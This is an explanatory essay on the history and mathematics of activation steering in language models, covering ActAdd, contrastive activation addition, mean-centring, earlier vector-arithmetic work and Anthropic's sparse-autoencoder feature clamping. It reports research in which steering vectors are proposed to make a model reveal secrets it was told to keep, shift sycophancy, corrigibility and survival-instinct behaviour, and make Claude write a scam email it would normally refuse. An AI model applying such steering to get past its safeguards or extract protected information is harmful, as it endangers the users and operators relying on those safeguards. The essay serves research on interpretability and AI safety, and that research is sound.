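Four of the 19 people thanked for feedback in the May post worked at Anthropic or OpenAI. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, led its interpretability research. Tristan Hume and Tamera Lanham also worked at Anthropic, and Leo Gao worked at OpenAI. Others on the list had previously worked at one of the companies, such as Neel Nanda at Anthropic and Paul Christiano at OpenAI.

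The acknowledgement makes it very likely that at least three people at Anthropic and one at OpenAI knew about activation addition in 2023. One of them was the head of the team that later published Anthropic's best-known steering work. But the acknowledgement is weak evidence of how much they contributed, since it could refer to an hour of detailed criticism or a single remark, and none of the four appears in the acknowledgements of the August paper.

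Hume's contribution is the only one of the four that the post describes. Turner and his colleagues had speculated that steering could change a model's priorities as well as its topics, and Hume suggested a way to test this on the language models of the time. As Turner recalled it, a researcher would tell a capable model to keep a secret, such as "I hate dogs", unless the user gave a password. After checking that the model kept the secret, the researcher would look for an "I can't keep secrets" vector and add it. If the idea was right, the model would reveal its secrets in many different situations, without further training. Turner gave a 65 per cent chance that a competent team could achieve this within eight months.

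The test is harder than making a model talk about weddings, because the vector would have to override an explicit instruction and work for secrets that weren't used to make it. A proposal like Hume's appears in the August paper, where Turner and colleagues suggest looking for vectors that make models reveal privileged information, as a warning against using such models where security matters. They don't credit the idea to anyone, so the connection with Hume is only probable.

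One commenter wrote that a reading group at DeepMind had just discussed the post, and that its members were confused about why it wasn't on arXiv, the server where most machine-learning papers first appear. Turner replied that an arXiv version was coming and that his team was working with Leech on a conference paper.

The group also drew on ideas from Anthropic. Turner and colleagues took their account of the residual stream from Elhage and colleagues. For the linear representation hypothesis, they cite *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic and Harvard whose authors include Hume and Olah. When Anthropic researchers later added directions to a residual stream, they were building on ideas that their own company had done much to spread, which makes it harder to trace any particular experiment of theirs to ActAdd.

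### Five versions of a preprint

The first version went up on arXiv on 20 August 2023 under the title *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*. It reorganised the post's material and added more systematic tests, including those on 300,000 web documents and on general knowledge. Leech records 190 hours of work on the paper.

In a new test, Turner and colleagues compared the probability that GPT-2-XL gave to each token with and without the wedding vector, using 500 of the web documents (about half a million tokens). For most tokens, the average change was small and followed roughly a bell curve. The exceptions were mainly tokens that became much more likely, and most of these were related to weddings. The tokens whose probability fell most had no obvious theme and changed less. Perplexity can improve for many reasons, and this result suggests that the improvement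 on wedding text came from wedding-related words.

Another test asked whether the method would be affordable on larger models. The researchers timed ordinary forward passes, then timed the same passes with an activation addition before layer 6, including the time needed to run the two steering prompts. They expressed the cost as

premium = (time with ActAdd ÷ time without) − 1

Across models from 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the slowdown from ActAdd stayed roughly flat in the OPT family and fell with size in the GPT family. They concluded that the method would remain practical for frontier models. This was an extrapolation, since the largest model they timed was far smaller than a frontier model, but it was reasonable because ActAdd needs only two extra runs on short prompts and an addition, and a researcher can save the vector and reuse it.

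Turner and colleagues also pointed out that AI companies could use the method behind the scenes on their own commercial models.

Four revisions followed, in which Juan J. Vazquez joined as the seventh author and the title became *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. The new title refers to the whole family of methods that change activations, whereas the old one focused on this method's lack of optimisation. The revisions also added the benchmarks on toxicity and sentiment. Readers of the May post had asked for quantitative comparisons with other methods. One had suggested toxicity as a test, but the benchmarks do not include the comparison he wanted, with vectors added to a model's weights.

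No conference seems to have accepted the paper. Its first version has a 2024 copyright line from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), but the AAAI template prints that line on submissions too, so it shows only that the group prepared the paper for the AAAI conference. The group later submitted it to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Leech's page on the paper links to the ICLR submission and reproduces its text but still classes the work as a preprint, and an author would normally report an acceptance.

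The ICLR text is more modest than the others. It describes OPT and LLaMA-3 as models used in earlier versions, so it must have been written after the benchmarks on those models. For the new tests, Turner and colleagues mainly steered the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1. They let it sample from all words, dropping the restricted sampling that had helped ActAdd's earlier fluency scores. They also added a second toxicity test using posts from /pol/, a politics board on the website 4chan that is notorious for abuse. The strongest competitor was Language Model Arithmetic (LMA), which combines the predictions of several models and can also use a classifier. As before, better results mean lower toxicity and higher sentiment scores.

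| Method | Toxicity, general prompts | Toxicity, /pol/ | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.127 | 0.323 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| ActAdd | 0.101 | 0.305 | 0.395 | 0.349 |
| FUDGE | 0.103 | 0.269 | 0.367 | 0.302 |
| PREADD | 0.099 | 0.234 | 0.420 | 0.339 |
| LMA with classifier | 0.090 | 0.205 | 0.471 | 0.459 |

ActAdd still cut toxicity by a fifth on the general prompts, and it changed the sentiment of more reviews than a written prompt did (the prompt scored 0.265 and 0.246). On /pol/ it reduced toxicity by only 6 per cent, less than any other method in the comparison, while LMA with a classifier reduced it by 37 per cent. ActAdd also produced the least fluent text in every test. Its disfluency score on /pol/ was 48.0, compared with 19.3 without steering, and no other method scored above 23.

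The authors changed their claims to match. In 2023 they had written that ActAdd preserves a model's performance on unrelated tasks, and they now wrote that it sometimes does. They explained that the method had at first seemed state of the art, but stronger methods had since appeared and its lead did not hold across datasets. Someone who reads only the arXiv versions will think more highly of ActAdd than its authors did by then.

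### Contrastive activation addition

Nina Rimsky, who now publishes as Nina Panickssery, joined SERI MATS in the summer of 2023, with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as her mentor. On 9 August, according to LessWrong, she posted an experiment on steering a chat model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Work on the method's successor had therefore begun before the first ActAdd preprint, which appeared eleven days later.

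The CAA paper followed in December 2023 and appeared at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Rimsky was first author, and her coauthors were Nick Gabrieli, Schulz, Meg Tong, Hubinger and Turner. The link from ActAdd to CAA is easy to document because the person who had the idea for ActAdd is also an author of the CAA paper. CAA is harder than ActAdd to call outside work. Rimsky began it as a trainee, but her mentor was an Anthropic employee, and she has since joined the company.

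CAA addresses the condition Turner had found hardest to satisfy, that the two inputs differ mainly in the intended way. The researcher collects many imperfect pairs instead of searching for one good one. Each pair is a question with two possible answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour. To study sycophancy, for example, a user in the question might describe his political views and ask for the model's opinion, with one answer agreeing with him and the other not. The researcher runs the model on the question twice, once followed by each letter, and records the activation at the letter, where the two texts first differ.

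The steering vector is the average difference over all N questions:

v = (1/N) × Σ [h(question, answer showing the behaviour) − h(question, other answer)]

Here h is the activation at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. CAA records only that position, so v is a single vector rather than the short sequence of vectors used in ActAdd.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first tracking sycophancy and the second tracking whether the answer was A or B. On one question the sycophantic answer is A, and the difference is (2, 3). On another the sycophantic answer is B, and the difference is (1, −3). Either pair on its own would give a vector that mostly pushes the model towards a letter, but their average is (1.5, 0), which contains only the sycophancy. This works only if the sycophantic answer is A about as often as it is B.

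Averaging can't remove a difference that accompanies the behaviour in most of the pairs, however many pairs there are. If the sycophantic answers were also usually more cheerful, the vector would make the model more cheerful too. Turner's group had described an example in its May post. In 2016 Tom White, who worked on image models, had found that a vector for smiling also made faces less masculine, because the women in his photographs smiled more often than the men. He solved the problem by balancing the two groups before averaging.

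Rimsky and colleagues steer the model by adding v at every position after the user's prompt, with a positive coefficient to strengthen the behaviour or a negative one to weaken it. Unlike ActAdd, CAA therefore applies v again at every word the model writes, which matters for long answers.

They tested the method on the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These were much closer to commercial assistants than GPT-2-XL, because Meta had trained them on human feedback to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The tests covered seven behaviours: sycophancy, hallucination, refusal, corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), a survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Most of the questions came from collections that Anthropic had published in 2022 for testing its own models. They built each vector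 from a few hundred to about a thousand pairs.

The researchers set aside 50 questions for each behaviour and measured the probability the steered model gave to the answer that showed it. They also had the model reply freely, without answer options, and used GPT-4 to rate the behaviour in each reply on a ten-point scale. Adding a vector generally increased the behaviour and subtracting the vector reduced it, with the strongest effects at layers somewhat before the middle of the model. Steering still had an effect when the model also had a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) or fine-tuning aimed at the same behaviour. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only slightly.

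The free replies are better evidence than the multiple-choice results. A vector built from the letters A and B could do well on multiple-choice questions without having much to do with sycophancy, but it would be unlikely to also make the model flatter people in ordinary prose. Each behaviour had only 50 test questions, so small differences between behaviours or layers mean little.

CAA is less convenient than ActAdd because the user must first write or find hundreds of questions. But the user no longer depends on one particular pair working, and the result is easier to test because the user can set aside some of the questions for testing.

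### Mean-centring

CAA needs two opposite answers to every question, and many targets have no obvious opposite. It isn't clear, for example, what the opposite of a fairy tale would be. Also in December 2023, Ole Jorgensen and three colleagues proposed a method for such cases, which they called mean-centring. The researcher averages the model's activations over texts that have the desired property, then subtracts the average over a broad sample of ordinary text:

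v = (mean activation on target texts) − (mean activation on ordinary texts)

The subtraction is necessary because a model's activations tend to share a large component, whatever the text is about. If the average activation is (11, 1) on ordinary text and (12, 3) on fairy tales (again, invented numbers), adding the fairy-tale average would mostly push the model in the direction that all texts share. Subtracting the ordinary average leaves the centred vector, (1, 2), which keeps only what is distinctive about fairy tales. Jorgensen and colleagues used such vectors to make text less toxic and to move stories towards a chosen genre.

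The reader who ran the blind test of "Love" against "Love" minus "Hate" had at first suspected, similarly, that the residual stream contains a constant component that nobody would want to add twice. By this reasoning, the group was doing a rough form of mean-centring when it subtracted the activations of a single space, as it usually did, but with one very short text in place of an average over ordinary text.

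Mean-centring and CAA both subtract the average activation of one set of texts from that of another, but they choose the second set differently. CAA averages the differences between paired texts, which equals the difference between the two sets' averages, so shuffling the pairs would give the same vector. The pairing is useful only because it ensures that the two sets match in everything except the behaviour.

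## How new was the recipe in 2023?

By May 2023, researchers had been subtracting vectors to isolate a concept for ten years, and had been changing language models' activations to control their output for more than three. In their May post, Turner's group acknowledged that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to the residual stream. They claimed only to be "the first to do so without using machine optimization" (gradient descent, for example) to find the vectors.

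An earlier method would refute that claim only if it steered a language model, did so by adding a vector to the activations, and obtained that vector without optimisation. Many earlier methods met one or two of these conditions.

### Subtraction in word and image models

The best-known vector arithmetic comes from word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues at Google published in 2013. They trained a small network to predict which words occur near each other, and the training gave every word a fixed vector. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen". (The usual test does not allow the three input words as answers. Without that rule, the nearest word is often "king" itself.)

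ActAdd uses the same kind of subtraction as word2vec. "Love" minus "Hate" should cancel whatever the two words have in common, just as "woman" minus "man" should. But word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence and writes no text, so there is no running model to add the difference to. ActAdd also seems to be more than word arithmetic inside GPT-2, since a vector made from raw word embeddings had failed to steer the model. A reader of the post pointed to a related 2016 paper on gender bias in word vectors, which had combined several differences, such as "she" minus "he", into a single gender direction.

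With image models, researchers could generate a picture from the altered vector. In 2015 Anders Larsen and colleagues trained a network to compress a picture of a face into a short vector and redraw the face from it. They averaged the vectors of faces that had some attribute, such as glasses, and subtracted the average for faces without it. When they added the result to the vector of another face, the network drew that face with glasses. CAA uses the same difference of means. Tom White also used this calculation for his 2016 smile vector, and he made the smile wider by raising the coefficient.

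Researchers also knew by then that relying on single examples was a problem. In 2015, Alec Radford and colleagues reported that they could combine the codes for a smiling woman, a neutral woman and a neutral man to produce a picture of a smiling man. Using one picture of each kind gave unstable results, so they averaged the codes for three.

In 2016, Paul Upchurch and colleagues published the closest precedent for how ActAdd extracts its vector. They took an existing photograph classifier, recorded its activations on faces with and without an attribute, subtracted one group's average from the other's, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations for a new photograph. ActAdd follows the same steps with prompts instead of photographs, and uses fewer examples. Because a classifier doesn't output images, they then had to search by gradient descent for a picture that would produce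 the altered activations. ActAdd needs no such search, because the language model's remaining layers turn the altered activations into text.

Gabriel Goh's essay *Decoding the Thought Vector*, also from 2016, is less closely related to ActAdd. Goh looked for a set of directions such that each code was a sum of only a few of them, then varied one direction at a time to see what changed. He needed no contrasting examples, so his way of finding directions is more like a sparse autoencoder's than ActAdd's. Both Goh and Radford later worked at OpenAI, so well before 2023 the company employed people who knew this kind of arithmetic.

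By 2020 researchers had applied the same arithmetic to text. Tianxiao Shen and colleagues trained a network to compress sentences into codes and reconstruct the sentences from them. They could then change a sentence's tense or sentiment by adding a difference between average codes. This counts against the novelty claim, since the output is text and the vector comes from plain subtraction. The claim still holds because Shen and colleagues had to build and train their network for the purpose, while OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to predict the next token. Turner and colleagues list as their first contribution the finding that activation arithmetic works in such a model.

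### Optimised vectors in language models

The Plug and Play Language Model, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues published in 2019, already steered GPT-2 through its activations. At each word, a small added model scored the text for the desired property, such as positive sentiment. Gradient descent then adjusted GPT-2's activations to raise the score before GPT-2 produced the word. The method needed a separate scoring model for each property and a new round of optimisation for every word.

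Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, gave steering vectors their name. They asked whether one vector could make the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, write a particular sentence. They started from a random vector z, added it to the activations, and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the sentence as probable as possible:

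ẑ = the z that maximises Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens, z)

Here x_t is the sentence's token at position t, and the model's weights stay fixed. GPT-2 reproduced the target sentences almost perfectly when they added the vector in layer 6 or 7 of its 12 layers, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts. It did so even when they added the vector only at the first position. Adding it to the word embeddings gave a score of 34, and adding it just before the output gave 7.

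This injection is very close to ActAdd's. Both methods add a fixed vector to the activations partway through the model, at the front of the text. But each of Subramani's vectors belonged to one sentence. Stored at two bytes per number, a vector of 768 numbers takes up 1,536 bytes, and the researchers put a 128-word text at about 896 bytes, so a vector could in principle just be a copy of its sentence. To check this, they tried to recover strings of random tokens. This worked less well than recovering real sentences, so the vectors do rely on what GPT-2 has learned about English. Even so, each vector is meant to make the model produce one particular sentence, whereas ActAdd's "Love" minus "Hate" vector makes a general kind of output more likely.

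Their experiment on sentiment comes much closer to the 2023 recipe. Subramani and colleagues found a steering vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, averaged each group and subtracted:

offset = (mean vector of target sentences) − (mean vector of source sentences)

To change a new sentence, they found that sentence's steering vector and added the offset, multiplied by a coefficient. At a coefficient of 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". "The taste is excellent!" became repetitive, garbled text about bitterness at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. Larger coefficients often made the text repeat itself, as they later did with ActAdd. Ten sentences per group worked nearly as well as 100.

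In 2022, researchers were already using a difference of means, scaled by a coefficient, to change what GPT-2 wrote. Their method differed from ActAdd in that they averaged vectors found by gradient descent, while ActAdd uses activations that the model computes in an ordinary run. They also had to run a separate search for each new sentence. In their review of earlier work, Turner and colleagues mention the style transfer and how much computation the searches took, but not the subtraction of means.

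The last precedent appeared only a month or so before the post. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, described a method called REMEDI, which changes what a model takes to be true of a person or thing. The user writes a statement such as "plays the oboe". The model reads it, and the software averages the activations over the statement to get h_attr. A trained linear map converts this average into a vector, which the software adds to the activation at the last token of a name:

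z = h_entity + W h_attr + b

Hernandez and colleagues trained a map, with parameters W and b, on 5,000 examples so that GPT-J would, for instance, continue "John went to work at" with "the concert hall" if John played the oboe. The trained map also worked for people and statements that were not in the training data.

In one test, GPT-J was given a sentence from someone's biography and had to pick the person's occupation from 28 options. Its accuracy was 55 per cent without REMEDI's edit and 71 per cent with it. With no biography in the prompt, the edit alone raised accuracy from 5 to 66 per cent. In another test, the new facts contradicted what the model had learned. The model ranked the new fact above the old one 80 per cent of the time when the new fact was in the prompt, and 98 per cent when REMEDI added it. But the edits had side effects. After an edit stating that Leonhard Euler worked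 in opera, the model also gave his birthplace as Venice.

REMEDI's formula contains ActAdd's as a special case. Let h_attr be the activation on the positive prompt, set W to multiply everything by c, and set b to −c h₋. The formula becomes

z = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

which is activation addition at a single position. ActAdd is REMEDI with the map fixed in advance, so that nobody has to train it. Hernandez and colleagues even tried leaving out the map, but only for reading the model's state. They used plain activations on a statement to predict when GPT-J would get a fact wrong. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance, plain activations scored 0.17 and REMEDI's trained vectors 0.26. They did not report steering with the plain activations, and that was the experiment Turner's group ran in its own form.

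Turner and colleagues credit both papers with pioneering activation engineering. ActAdd's real advance was to remove the training, but their description of REMEDI makes ActAdd look a little newer than it was. They class REMEDI among the methods that run a gradient-based search for every query, although it trains one map and reuses it. They also present control through natural language as a step beyond both papers, although REMEDI users already write the desired fact in plain English.

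### Swapped activations and subtracted weights

Interpretability researchers also used activation patching, which changes activations without optimisation. A researcher runs a model on two prompts and copies some activations from one run into the other. If copying the activations at "Paris" into a run about Rome changes the answer, those activations probably carry information about the city.

Patching is also a special case of activation addition. Suppose the user's prompt is the same as the negative steering prompt, and the coefficient is 1. Then h equals h₋, and

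h′ = h₋ + (h₊ − h₋) = h₊

Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's and adding the result back to the first replaces the first prompt's activations with the second's. Researchers had made such replacements for years to find where a model keeps information, so in a sense they were already adding unoptimised differences to language models, but at one fixed strength and on one particular prompt. ActAdd went further by applying the difference to unrelated prompts, scaling it up, and checking whether the model still wrote sensible text.

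Task vectors apply the subtraction to weights. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, published in December 2022, Gabriel Ilharco, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted the original weights from the new ones:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

Adding τ to the original weights makes the model better at the task. Subtracting it makes the model worse, which is useful when the task is undesirable. For example, subtracting the vector for writing toxic text makes a model less toxic.

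### Does the claim hold?

None of these methods has all the properties in the group's claim. The table's first column covers ActAdd's extraction step, and the second covers its injection step.

| Earlier method | Subtracts a network's vectors for contrasting inputs | Changes a language model's activations | Finds its vector without optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec analogies | Yes | No | Yes |
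| Attribute vectors for faces (Larsen, White, Upchurch) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Goh's directions | No | No | No |
| Shen's sentence codes | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Plug and Play | No | Yes | No |
| Subramani and colleagues | Only optimised vectors | Yes | No |
| Hernandez and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Activation patching | No, copies them | Yes | Yes |
| Task vectors | No, subtracts weights | No | No |

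Shen's sentence codes and activation patching are the closest earlier work. One of them could count as first under a broad definition of "language model" or "adding a vector", but the group's claim to be first holds as they worded it. Machine learning has so many papers that there could still be an earlier example nobody in the discussion had read.

The claim also gives the group little credit for the subtraction, which was routine in image models by 2016, or for the idea of a steering vector, which Subramani and colleagues had already named. A company researcher who subtracts average activations may have learned to do so from ActAdd or CAA, but could equally have started from the smile vector. Using the same extraction method is therefore far from proof of influence.

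The remaining novelty, doing without optimisation, was valuable in practice. Subramani's method needs a search for every sentence and REMEDI needs thousands of training examples, whereas Turner's group could try a new idea in minutes. They described this faster feedback as the main benefit.

### The argument under the post

The dispute in the comments began over citations. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, asked for more thorough sections on related work in posts like this one. He had spent many minutes looking for a discussion of task vectors and found one brief sentence in a footnote. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that Hendrycks had misread the post. Ambiguous formatting made the literature review appear to cover two papers, when it covered 14.

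Hendrycks accepted the correction but did not think it resolved his complaint. He argued that if one method changes activations and the other changes weights, readers need to know why that matters, preferably from experiments comparing the two. In another thread, he suggested that each approach has its own strengths. For example, deceptive behavior that a model rarely shows might be easier to find in its weights than in its activations.

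A commenter called jsteinhardt, apparently the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, took Hendrycks's side. He couldn't tell whether the post was basically the same as the task-vector paper, but provisionally assumed it was. He added that most people with the expertise to raise such points on LessWrong had given up doing so because of responses like the one Hendrycks was getting.

Turner answered that the two were very different, because his group didn't change the weights and needed no fine-tuning, and he offered a clearer sentence saying so. He didn't think Habryka had been nitpicking, because the correction had improved Hendrycks's understanding of the post. He added, with some irony, that he had written the literature review with jsteinhardt's earlier complaints about LessWrong posts in mind.

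In a longer and friendlier reply, jsteinhardt called the post far more thorough than most on the site and agreed that it cited work from nearly all the relevant branches. But he saw that work as variations on one idea, changing activations or weights to control a model as it runs. He said the variations differed in whether they learned the direction or found it by averaging, whether they applied it to activations or weights, and whether they used images or text, and that what works for activations usually works for weights and vice versa. He therefore thought Turner's group had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use it cared about, and that describing activation additions as a new way of interacting with language models could mislead readers. He thought it might already have misled Thomas Kwa, who had praised the post highly. Turner thanked him and said the comment would probably improve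 both the post and the paper.

The two men disagreed less about the facts than the tone of the exchange suggests. Nobody in it cited a paper that refuted the group's claim. jsteinhardt would have been surprised if no one working on controlled text generation had tried modifying activations, but he wasn't sure and gave no example. (Dathathri and colleagues had done so, using optimisation.) He objected that the claim rested on differences he considered minor, and that the post's more enthusiastic sentences went beyond the claim. He was right about those sentences, because a reader who saw only "a new way" would not have guessed how much of the method was old.

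Whether the difference between weights and activations is minor depends on the method. Each layer of GPT-2 ends by adding a bias, a fixed list of numbers that is part of the weights, to the residual stream at every position. Adding the same steering vector at every position therefore has exactly the same effect as adding that vector to the previous layer's bias, which is a small weight edit.

ActAdd is not equivalent to adding one fixed vector at every position, because it adds different vectors at the first few positions and nothing elsewhere. Task vectors aren't equivalent to that either, because they change the weights that multiply the activations, which makes their effect depend on the input.

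Algebra can't show which method works better, so Hendrycks's request for experiments was the most useful part of the thread, though the preprint never addressed it. Turner had no firm view. He found task vectors exciting and told Hendrycks that if activation additions changed little more than style, they would probably matter less than task vectors.

### Is averaging one step of gradient descent?

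jsteinhardt also wrote that simple averaging is more or less the same as one step of gradient descent. If so, "without optimisation" would be a thin distinction. He gave no derivation, but the statement is exactly true in one standard case.

Suppose a researcher has N activations h_i, half from texts that show a trait (y_i = 1) and half from texts that don't (y_i = 0). She wants to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tells the two groups apart. In logistic regression, the probe gives the probability that an activation comes from the first group as

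p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = ½. Training adjusts the vector w and the number b to reduce the average prediction error, measured by the usual log loss. The gradient of that loss with respect to w is

(1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i) h_i

Training starts with w and b at zero, so every p_i is ½. Gradient descent moves against the gradient by a step size η, and the first step gives

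w = (η/N) Σ (y_i − ½) h_i

Each activation from the first group counts +½ and each from the second −½. There are N/2 in each group, so with μ₊ and μ₋ as the groups' average activations,

w = (η/4)(μ₊ − μ₋)

That is the difference of means multiplied by a constant, which can be included in the steering coefficient. With one text in each group, the difference is h₊ − h₋, the ActAdd vector at one position. Ordinary linear regression gives the same direction if the labels are +1 and −1.

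The groups must be the same size for the first step to contain only what differs between them. Suppose the activations are (3, 2) with the trait and (1, 2) without it, and the step size is 4. With one example of each, the first step gives (2, 0). With three copies of the first and one of the second, it gives (4, 2), where the second number is no longer zero even though it is the same in both groups' activations.

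The result holds only for the first step. As training goes on, the examples the probe still gets wrong have more influence on its updates, and it gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary for unrelated reasons. Its final direction can be quite different from the difference of means. A better classifier also isn't necessarily a better steering vector. Hernandez and colleagues chose not to train their map as a classifier because a model may encode information that has no influence on what it writes.

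The derivation therefore shows that ActAdd is closely related to linear probes, and it supports jsteinhardt's view that learned and averaged directions belong in the same category. A researcher who trained a probe for only one step and added the result to the residual stream would have been doing activation addition.

The link between ActAdd and earlier steering methods is much weaker. Subramani and colleagues followed the gradient of the model's own output, working backwards through the network from a target sentence, rather than training a classifier on activations. The first step of that search is not a difference between two activations, and there is no reason to expect it to point in the same direction as one. Hernandez and colleagues also trained through the model's output. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a real difference from both methods when they contrast computing a vector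 "with forward passes" and learning one "with backward passes".

A mathematical equivalence can't show that somebody had already run the experiment. An expert in 2022 could have inferred from it that "Love" minus "Hate" was a sensible direction to try, but not that GPT-2-XL would still write readable English with five times that vector added to its activations.

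## Did Anthropic's feature steering use the same recipe?

Anthropic's best-known steering work changes a model's activations in almost the same way as activation addition, but finds its directions differently. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) described millions of directions they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They steered the model along some of these directions, mainly to check that they had understood what the directions represented. Anthropic published the paper on its website on 21 May 2024, a year after the GPT-2-XL post, and put it on arXiv in May 2026.

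### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers using ActAdd start with a concept and look for its direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that finds directions in a large collection of activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction represents.

The approach relies on the linear representation hypothesis and on a second idea, superposition. A language model seems to need far more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions, so the concepts can't all have directions at right angles to one another. But a space with thousands of dimensions can fit an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts matter at any one token, the model can use these directions without much interference. Each activation would then be roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and the SAE is meant to recover that set.

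An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes one number for each of its F features:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here x is the model's activation, w_i and b_i are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from those numbers:

x̂ = b + f₁(x) d₁ + … + f_F(x) d_F

The vector d_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one, and b is a learned constant. Training minimises

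‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + … + f_F(x))

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises active features, so the network learns to reconstruct each activation with as few of them as it can. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the features should represent.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

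The researchers interpreted features by looking at the texts that activated them most strongly. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and several other languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text.

In autumn 2023, Anthropic's researchers used an SAE on a one-layer model, and a separate group led by Hoagy Cunningham published similar results. Cunningham was working at Anthropic by the time of the Claude paper, which he co-wrote.

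### Clamping a feature

To steer, Templeton and colleagues first split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and whatever the reconstruction missed:

x = x̂ + e

They then "clamped" one feature, which means that they replaced its value f_i(x) with a number c of their choice. They left the other features alone and added the error e back:

x′ = x̂ + (c − f_i(x)) d_i + e = x + (c − f_i(x)) d_i

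The constant, the other features and the error cancel, so clamping adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the original activation. Adding the error back preserves the information that the SAE failed to capture.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the SAE has two features, one for bridges with direction (0.6, 0.8) and one for food with direction (1, 0). At some token, the bridge feature is at 2 and the food feature is at 3. Leaving out the constant, the reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 3 × (1, 0) = (4.2, 1.6). If the real activation is (4.5, 1.5), the error is (0.3, −0.1). Clamping the bridge feature to 12 changes the reconstruction to (10.2, 9.6), and adding the error gives (10.5, 9.5). The activation has moved by (6, 8), which is 12 − 2 = 10 times the bridge direction. At a token where the bridge feature was inactive, the same clamp would add 12 times the direction, or (7.2,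 9.6).

In ActAdd, the corresponding formula is h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋). Both methods add a scaled vector to the residual stream, but ActAdd's multiplier is fixed, while clamping's multiplier shrinks when the feature is already active. This difference hardly matters for strong steering. Templeton and colleagues measured c in multiples of the highest value the feature had reached on the SAE's training data. If c is ten times that maximum and the feature's natural value is between zero and the maximum, clamping adds between nine and ten times the maximum. The difference matters when c is small. Clamping a feature to zero removes it wherever it appears and changes nothing elsewhere, which adding a fixed vector cannot do.

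The two methods also differ in where they add the vector. Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at every token position, including those in the user's question, while ActAdd changes only the first few positions and CAA changes only those after the prompt. This matters in practice, but it is only a difference in settings. In a later post, Anthropic described feature steering as "adding a constant in the direction of that feature".

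Most of the experiments used values of c between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically repeated one token indefinitely. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude said it was the bridge. With a feature for sycophantic praise at five times its maximum, it told a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses" that he was an unmatched genius. With a scam-email feature at ten times its maximum, it wrote a fraudulent request for money that it would normally refuse to write.

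Some examples are harder to explain as just a change of topic. One feature responded to many kinds of error in computer code. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum, Claude invented an error message for a correct program. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum, Claude gave the output a faulty program would have produced without the fault. Another feature responded to functions that add numbers. Clamping it to five times its maximum made Claude answer 3 when asked for the output of a program that multiplied 1 by 2.

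Like the GPT-2-XL demonstrations, these are individual examples that the researchers chose. They are strong evidence that some features affect the model's behaviour in the expected way, but they don't show how many of the 34 million features do.

### Where contrast comes in

Feature steering differs from activation addition in how it extracts the vector. It gets the direction d_i from training the SAE, whereas activation addition subtracts one prompt's activations from another's. SAE training uses gradient descent, so feature steering also doesn't find its vector without optimisation, which Turner's group had claimed as new.

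Contrasting prompts can still help a researcher choose a feature. In their simplest search, Templeton and colleagues ran one relevant prompt and looked at which features were most active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature they later made famous was the most active one at "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". But often the most active features related to punctuation or syntax. The researchers then used several prompts, kept the features that were active on all of them, and discarded any that were also active on "negative" prompts without the concept. Like "Hate" in "Love" minus "Hate", the negative prompts remove what the examples share besides the concept, but they only narrow the list of features and don't change the features' directions.

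The SAE formulas also show how the two kinds of vector are related. Writing each steering prompt's activation as a reconstruction plus an error gives

h₊ − h₋ = Σ [f_i(h₊) − f_i(h₋)] d_i + (e₊ − e₋)

An ActAdd vector is therefore a weighted sum of every feature on which the two prompts differ, plus the difference between the two prompts' error terms. A typical token has up to about 300 active features, so a single pair of prompts could differ on hundreds of them, most unrelated to the intended concept. Feature steering uses only one term of this sum.

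That should make a feature cleaner than a difference vector, but the feature may also leave out too much. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to clamp features well outside their natural range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because related features are normally active together, and they were changing only one. A difference vector changes all the related features at once.

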